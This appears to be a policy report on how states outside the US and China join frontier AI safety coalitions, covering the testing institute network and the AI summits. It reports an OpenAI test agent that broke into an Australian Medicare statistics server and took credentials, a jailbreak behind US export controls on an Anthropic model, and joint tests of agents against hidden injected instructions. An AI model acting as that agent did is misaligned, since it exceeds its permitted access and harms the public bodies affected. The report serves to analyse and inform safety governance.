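# Multilateral coalitions for frontier AI safety that include states outside the core developers

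## Who is outside the circle of frontier AI developers, and why coalitions want them

A multilateral coalition for frontier AI safety is a group of states that work together to reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems. Some coalitions only sign a common statement at a summit, while others bind their members by treaty. Companies in the United States and China build most of these systems, but the risks reach every country. States that build none therefore have reasons to join, and the coalitions' founders have reasons to include them. Some bodies give these states a vote, some give them a seat without a vote, and some give them only a text to sign.

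### Frontier AI, developer states and middle powers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can be defined by the amount of computation used in training or by capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that other products are built on) trained using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese research institutions with foreign contributors, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold. Its definition also includes models that lead in one specialised domain, and the software agents and robots that run on them.

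The choice of definition affects which states count as developers. A fixed compute threshold doesn't change as training gets cheaper, so in time a company could pass 10^26 operations and still be well behind the best models. A capability test keeps the circle small, but somebody has to judge who leads. The wider wording could also bring in states that few people now count as developers. For example, a Japanese firm with the world's best factory-robot models would arguably be at the frontier of a specialised domain.

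Developer states are the states where companies build frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies them using California's training-compute threshold. A state hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model at or above that threshold, according to published estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold.

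Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, has its head office in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is a Californian company. Whether Britain is a developer state therefore depends on whether one counts the laboratory or its parent. Schwab and colleagues use their test to find out whether a state can regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities, and that purpose helps somewhat here. Britain can regulate an office in London, but it has much less hold over an American parent that decides what to train and where. The common usage, which counts only the United States and China as developer states, is thus safe for France and defensible for Britain.

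A middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how frontier AI is used because of its market, expertise or influence. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, and earlier writing on AI applied the term only to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample of twenty jurisdictions. Under either definition, many states are neither developers nor middle powers, so a coalition's promise to include outsiders may cover only middle powers.

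### How concentrated development is

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, compiles several measures of the gap. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The count probably understates the concentration at the very top, because "notable" is a lower bar than "frontier" and Brookings rates the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones. The Stanford AI Index estimates private investment in 2025 at close to $286 billion in American AI and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money.

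Capital spending gives a rough idea of who controls computing capacity. Brookings puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure. On 30 July, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI computing centres, which it calls "gigafactories". It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for €20 billion or more from private investors. Together, the public and private money would be about a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in a single year. These sums are a poor guide to where the computers are located, since American companies also build data centres abroad.

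Owning computing hardware does not make a country independent either. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that the United States will still have jurisdiction over the cluster through its chips.

### The Medicare files

Two events in June 2026 show how this concentration can affect an outside state. In the first, OpenAI was testing an experimental agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent was for internal use and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. One of its tasks was to find how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI meant it to use published statistics.

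Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's later statement, set out by agency in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

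The Australian government learned of this slowly. OpenAI began searching its past training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it arrived. The email also said, wrongly, that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

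The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew of it, at least 29 more before the company wrote to the Australian government, and another nine within the government. A duty to report within a few days would have shortened the second delay, and a named contact would have shortened the third. Neither would have shortened the first, which depended on a company reviewing its own records.

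Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September and complained of the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), which said the breach might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Australian government has since announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. A national regulator can punish a company that does business in Australia, but it can't examine a training run in the United States without help from the developer or the developer's government.

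### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second event began on 9 June, when Anthropic, an American developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. The order was a private letter from the Commerce Department that required American permission for access by foreigners, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos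 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, named Amazon as the partner that had found it. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government's letter gave no specifics to check its claim against. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, nineteen days after they lost it.

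American customers lost Fable 5 too, but the order was based on nationality, and Americans were better placed to change it. Anthropic negotiated the terms for restoring access with American officials. A set of American organisations regained Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, while at the end of the month the company was still discussing wider access, including for its international partners. The order made no exception for British users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

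The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes the European Commission's spokesman as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The researchers in the article disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete at that level and should secure access by contract, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission acknowledged in a July action plan that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who may use them.

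### What coalitions and outsiders want from each other

Röttger proposes a trade, and outsiders have things to offer, although writers disagree about how much leverage these give. Brookings notes that the American chip industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on silicon), wafers and high-bandwidth memory. A coalition that wanted to track the chips in large training runs would find much of the supply chain in those places. The EU's market is another asset, since American technology companies have changed their conduct to keep access to it. Outsiders can also offer land and electricity for data centres, which matter more as developers look abroad for room to build.

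Outsiders also hold information, because a state that looks after servers may see traces of a misbehaving agent before the developer does. The Medicare breach happened on an Australian server, but Australia did not notice it before the developer did, and Albanese ordered the investigation to find out why. Many other governments would probably do no better at present, since fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Expertise is less scarce than such arrangements. In July Britain's institute described nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action during its tests.

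Coalitions have two further reasons to invite outsiders. The first is legitimacy. A government will more readily enforce a rule it helped to write, and states that carry the risk can fairly object if two others decide how much of it is acceptable. The second is to prevent safe havens, since a company could in principle move its training runs to a non-member state if the coalition made development costly. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so a company would have many places with lighter rules to choose from. For now this is mostly a future risk, because a haven also needs chips, power and skilled people in quantities that only a few states can offer, and those are the states a coalition would most want as members.

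Outsiders want access to the models. The EU was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing after Washington had lifted its order, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Outsiders also want expertise, because a government that cannot test a model must rely on the developer's account of what it can do. The Medicare case shows why they want early warning. They also want a say in decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

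### Forms of membership and decision

A coalition can meet some of these wishes and refuse others, and a few terms from diplomacy and economics describe how.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A state with a full part in a body's decisions | Germany in the European Union, where its ministers vote on laws |
| Partner state | A state that takes part in a body's work without a full part in its decisions | Ghana, an observer since 2025 on the Council of Europe committee that drafted an AI treaty |
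| Endorser | A state or leader that has signed a political statement and taken on no legal duty by doing so | Kenya, which put its name to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 |
| Accession | The legal step by which a state joins a treaty it did not sign at the start | France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in 1992 |
| Consensus | A decision passes if no member objects, so every member holds a veto | NATO, where the objection of one ally stops a decision |
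| Qualified majority | A decision passes if a set share of members, higher than half, votes for it | The Council of the EU, where most laws need 55 per cent of the member states, with 65 per cent of the population |
| Club good | A benefit that a coalition can give to members and withhold from others | Early access to an unreleased model for testing |

If a coalition prevents a disaster, states that never joined are protected too, so each state can expect the protection without accepting any duties. To attract members, a coalition therefore needs to offer a club good, meaning a benefit that only members receive, and access to models is the obvious candidate. But companies own the models, and Washington has shown that it can cut off foreign users within hours. A coalition can promise its members American models only if the United States belongs to it, and only for as long as Washington agrees.

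Five questions bring out the differences between one coalition and another:

1. *Who decides on entry?* A founding state may choose the members by invitation, the existing members may vote, or a treaty may stand open to any state that accepts its terms.
2. *What do partners receive?* Access to a model is worth more to a health ministry or a testing institute than a seat at an annual meeting, and a body may offer the seat because it has no access to give.
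3. *What do they owe?* The answer can be nothing beyond a signature, or it can be money, staff, incident reports or changes in national law.
4. *How are decisions taken?* Under consensus the smallest member can stop a rule. Under a qualified majority it can lose the vote and still have to obey.
5. *What has come of it?* Joint tests, warnings that arrived in time and changes in what developers do all count for more here than declarations or the number of flags at a summit.

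## The network of government AI testing institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes, or offices that do similar work, in a network. It took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. The United States is the only member that is clearly a developer state. The members run tests together, which provides better evidence of what outside states can contribute and what they receive than a signed declaration does.

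### How the ten members came together

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition" to build a network "among key partners". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists possible work for the network, including exchanging tests and data sets, sharing information about models, and monitoring harms and incidents. Germany and Italy signed, but Kenya, India and China did not. The next day, Indian and Kenyan ministers joined a broader declaration, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

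The list of the Network's initial members came from the US government. In September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confirmed that Kenya would be the last of them, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the think tank CSIS. When the Network first met, in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States became the chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, while France also has its own seat. The same ten were still the only members in July 2026.

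None of the founding documents explains why Kenya was included in the network. It can't have been because Kenya had an institute, since CSIS noted shortly before the launch that neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set one up. The American government announced the list of members and hosted the launch, and the most likely explanation is that it wanted an African member, but this is an inference.

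India's absence is just as hard to explain. The public record shows no difference between its standing in May 2024 and Kenya's, and the Network arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. It is unknown whether India ever asked to join. The obstacles to China's membership are clearer. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed to American concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China also had no official national institute at the time, though several Chinese organisations did comparable work. They suggested admitting China as a non-voting associate, or admitting specific Chinese institutions as observers. The Network has announced neither step.

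### A group without published rules

Adan, Guest and Araujo found that the Network had no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions. It had no secretariat either, so British and American officials did the organising. The Network appears to have published no rule on admission, observers or voting since then. CSIS described the default as "consensus or opt-in".

A member that dislikes a project can veto it under consensus, but under opt-in it can only stay out while the others carry on. For example, the United States took no part in the Network's latest published joint test, for reasons nobody has made public. The other nine members completed it, using the American institute's published code for one set of tasks. Attendance at meetings also varies. When the Network's directors met in July 2025, the Australian Government listed representatives from the United States and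 seven other members, but none from Kenya.

Both 2024 studies recommended firmer rules. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers, in which only states with an established institute or an equivalent body would vote. CSIS wanted new members to show some expertise before joining and larger contributors to have more say. Under the three tiers, Kenya would probably have entered as an associate, in effect a partner state. Without such rules, Kenya received the same standing on paper as Britain or Japan, but a country such as Nigeria has no procedure for applying and no grounds for contesting a refusal.

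### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, the latest in July 2025. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists the benchmarks as GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0 and MMMLU, which cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and exam questions in many languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

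*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which dealt with safeguards and took place in early 2025. The institutes translated just under 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts were about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and others were jailbreak attempts. Singapore's institute then put the prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its verdicts. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that changed the results.

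Safeguards were generally a little weaker in the other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9 per cent of the time in Japanese. Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand.

The third exercise tested agents instead of chat. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on hacking. In Singapore's strand, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if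 it refused the criminal task or ignored the hidden instruction. The testers used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

The larger of the two models passed about 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent. The best combinations of model and task type reached only 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the chat exercise. The models and tasks differed between the two exercises, so Seah and colleagues treat the gap only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe. Each result comes from a single run.

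Some members changed the test to see how the results would differ. France tried another model and gave the automated judge simpler instructions. Korea found that varying the randomness of the model's output made no significant difference, and that larger versions of the model were mostly safer. In the hacking strand, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on puzzles from two public collections and varied the settings. The choice of collection affected the success rate far more than any of the settings did. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped. If this holds for other models, two institutes could compare results without matching every setting, provided they had used the same puzzles.

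Members contributed very unequally to these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records who did what, based on the published reports. The table gives each member's main role in each exercise. Every leader also ran models. "Helped" covers members that translated, reviewed, analysed or wrote tasks but have no recorded model runs. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders.

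| Member | Pilot, 2024 | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Helped | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Led | Helped |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not named | Helped | Ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Helped | Ran models |
| European Union | Not named | Helped | Ran models |
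| Canada | Not named | Helped | Helped |
| Kenya | Not named | Helped | Helped |

Singapore, which has no frontier developer, led part of every exercise. It had built a testing platform, Moonshot, before the Network first met, and the other members used it. A small state can evidently lead this kind of work if it brings tools that other members need.

### What a member with few staff can contribute

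Kenya had four named contributors in the third exercise, while Singapore had twelve. The Kenyans wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agent would need. Apart from the two leaders, France was the only other member to add new tasks. The Kenyans also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, judged the agents' behaviour in that language and helped to analyse the hacking tests.

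Language work is a real contribution because the automated judges did worst in the languages where the big institutes had the least expertise. Their ratings differed from the human reviewers' most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. In the second exercise, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A tester who relied on an automated score and spoke no Kiswahili could easily miss that. India's absence weakened this work, since the Network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute.

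A member can take part without a large institute of its own. For the second exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In 2025 Australia and Canada also led the writing of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, work that required no test runs.

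Adan and colleagues (2026) nonetheless criticize the bargain. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and they found no record that Kenya had the right to rerun them. Kenya gained a say in the content of the tests but not the means to conduct one. They propose that every participant lead at least one group of tasks and get direct access to the models.

This criticism is fair, but it rests on limited evidence from published reports, which may leave out work that smaller members did. Canada, a rich country, ran no models either, so the split may reflect a choice to specialise. In the second exercise, the models were free to download and Singapore published the data sets, so a Kenyan team that wanted to repeat the work would need computing power and staff time more than permission. The developer of the closed model in the third exercise, however, could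 end access to it.

### The new name and the agreed methods

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting changing priorities. By then, the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively.

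The first product under the new name was a short list of points on which the members agreed, published in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, there were eight:

1. An evaluation needs a clear purpose, fixed before the work starts.
2. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
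3. They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and should hold up outside the test.
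8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would object to these in principle, though the last probably came partly from the joint exercises. The members left open the harder questions of how to test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, as opposed to models alone, and what to test first when money and staff are short. They also did not settle how much evaluators should publish if the details could help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability, how flexible report templates should be, or whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm.

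The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, written for outside evaluators, covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and log and debug a test. Three institutes also published papers on the open questions. Singapore recommended testing complete systems in realistic settings. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as data sets on biological or cyber weapons. France advised evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests. Each paper gives one institute's views and does not bind the others. The AI Security Institute's account mentions no paper on report templates or risk models.

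### American interests and British methods

The American institute has been open about why it takes part. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and describes the aim as technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also notes that the February points reflect much of the institute's own work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

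In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with "other 'middle powers'" such as France, Germany and Canada. Germany has no seat of its own in the Network. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute after its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kendall promised guidance on evaluation for July, which the Network delivered. She also said that this work should not weaken Britain's ties with the United States.

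The United States and middle powers can both gain from the network as long as they are sharing test methods. American companies would rather face one set of methods than ten, and CSIS argued in 2024 that working alongside the EU's AI Office would help Washington influence rules that fall mainly on American firms. Middle powers get methods that they could not easily develop alone.

The AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models through its own agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Kendall offered to share lessons from its tests, but not to let others take part. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo had advised against extending such access to the whole Network. They feared leaks through members with weaker security, and they doubted that companies would agree, because the Network has no power over them. Those are good reasons, but they leave access, the benefit outsiders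 want most, to agreements between developers and one or two governments.

### Whether the technical remit avoids the hard decisions

The argument for a narrow remit is that it lets very different governments work together. A member can translate prompts or write test tasks on fraud without agreeing with the others on whether to slow AI development. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought that the Network should not address how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence. The record since then gives their view some support, as the Network kept producing work after a change of government in Washington and the loss of its original name.

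The objection is that the members can cooperate because nothing they decide has consequences for a developer. The reports on the second and third exercises do not identify which model did better. A Kenyan bank choosing a model for its customers would learn that one of the two resisted fraud more often, but not which one. The members have not used a joint exercise to assess whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Network has set no threshold at which a developer should stop. The open question about risk models suggests that the members cannot yet agree even to require that a test be connected to a possible harm.

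Even technical testing involves value judgements. In the third exercise, the annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. All the members discussed what counted as a failure, but Singapore wrote the annotation guides. If a state only supplies translations, other states may decide for it which behaviour is safe.

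On balance, the claim holds for modest cooperation. The membership is less mixed than it looks, since nine of the ten members are rich and neither China nor India belongs. The members have not tried to agree on how much risk is acceptable, so nobody knows whether trying would split them. That question is more pressing now that the Paris Call, one of the leaders' initiatives of autumn 2026, relies on the Network.

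Some useful work requires no agreement on acceptable risk, but the Network doesn't appear to have done it. The signatories in Seoul named incident monitoring as a possible joint task, which would require little more than a list of contacts and a promise to pass warnings on. Australia, Britain and the United States had belonged to the Network for almost two years when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach in September 2026, yet the warning took nine days to reach Australia's institute.

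## The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that each end with a declaration for governments to sign. There have been four since 2023, and the testing Network grew out of the second. The series has no charter, secretariat or fixed membership. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and the governments that sign the declaration only endorse it. In the first declaration, 28 countries warned of catastrophic harm, but the latest, which 90 countries signed, does not contain the word "risk".

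### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) called the participants "leading AI nations", although they included Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda. All the guests, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand added its name a year later.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says the most capable models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. It names cybersecurity, biotechnology and the loss of human control as particular concerns, and says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories themselves promised shared research, national policies suited to each country, and another meeting, little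 of which anyone could check.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU, met ten companies to discuss safety testing, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The group did not include China or any African or Latin American state.

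South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China took part in the talks without signing, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. Countries that did not sign did not necessarily object to the text, and Ireland probably didn't, since the EU signed it.

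The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model's risks would be severe if it could help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra protection, and to have proposals ready before the next summit. The British government led its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this plan.

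In Seoul, developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to use the Paris summit to present their plans for managing severe risks. The signatories included a Chinese developer, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-host, and invited far more governments. Australia attended with more than 90 other countries, according to the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). The first official list of signatories to the summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Press reports usually give a total of 61, so another signatory may have joined after the list came out.

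The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says their reasons were very different, and quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Britain's complaint was that the text did too little. In The Wire's *Paris AI Summit*, the British prime minister's office said only that it had been unable to agree to every part. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley, are missing from the Paris list too, but it is unclear whether they refused.

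Most of the Paris statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest. On safety, the signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", which roughly means the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had wanted ready for Paris, and it does not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control.

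India held the fourth summit in February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The official list of those that joined the declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier counts were lower because governments were still joining. The total was 88 on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought it to 91, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed.

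The New Delhi signatories wrote of AI's dangers that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Governments at Bletchley had used similar but stronger wording a little over two years earlier, when they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks" and of how to address them. The news agency AFP nevertheless found a cautious tone on dangers ranging from surveillance to new pathogens, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The declaration names none of these dangers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the Indian government also announced voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the declaration does not mention.

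### Why the wording weakened

The table sets the size of each group against the strongest wording that it accepted. The figures come from the official lists.

| Text | Countries signing | African countries among them | Strongest wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 3 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 0 | A "broad range of risks" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3 | Weapons, escape from oversight, and a plan for thresholds |
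| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 7 | None; praise for the earlier summits |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 12 | None; "potential security aspects" |

The table gives mixed evidence on whether larger groups agree on less. The two largest groups signed the two texts that contain nothing on severe risk, but at Seoul the larger group signed the more specific text. Within two days, 27 countries agreed on detailed language about severe risks, while ten of them had just signed something much vaguer. The leaders may have left the detail to their ministers. Even so, the group that wrote the most specific text of the series included Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

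Newcomers also do not seem to have forced the older signatories to give way. Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26 signed in New Delhi, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The 26 could have refused to sign, as Britain had in Paris.

India delayed the release of its declaration by a day to collect more signatures, but it did not weaken the paragraph on security at the last moment to get them. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February. In that draft, the list of countries is still a row of placeholders, but the security paragraph already matches the final version word for word. India may still have kept the paragraph mild from the start because it wanted a long list of signatories.

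The hosts' priorities explain more, since a host that wants investors has little reason to open with catastrophic risks. Britain had called its meeting to discuss safety. France wanted investment in its AI industry and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Before the summit, it had also set up working groups on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. India wanted to catch up with the United States and China and expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the New Delhi meeting more of a trade show than a policy conference.

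The other possible explanation is the change of government in Washington. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the United States, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign there. His return explains the missing US signature better than it explains the words left out of the text. France had planned most of its agenda while Joe Biden was still president, and softening the text to please the new administration would have failed, since the United States still did not sign.

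American influence is more plausible in New Delhi. The signatories there endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", and the United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda had the industry's approval. Her reading fits the text, but it doesn't show that Washington asked for the wording. India had its own reasons to favour industry, and no record of the negotiations is public. Britain's decision to sign is odd either way, because the New Delhi text did less than the Paris text, which Britain had rejected for doing too little.

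Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially because France and India widened the guest list and the agenda at the same time. The evidence suggests that the number of countries alone did not weaken the wording. A host that cared about severe risk got a varied group of nearly thirty countries to write about it, though no host has yet tried this with ninety.

### The proposal for two tracks

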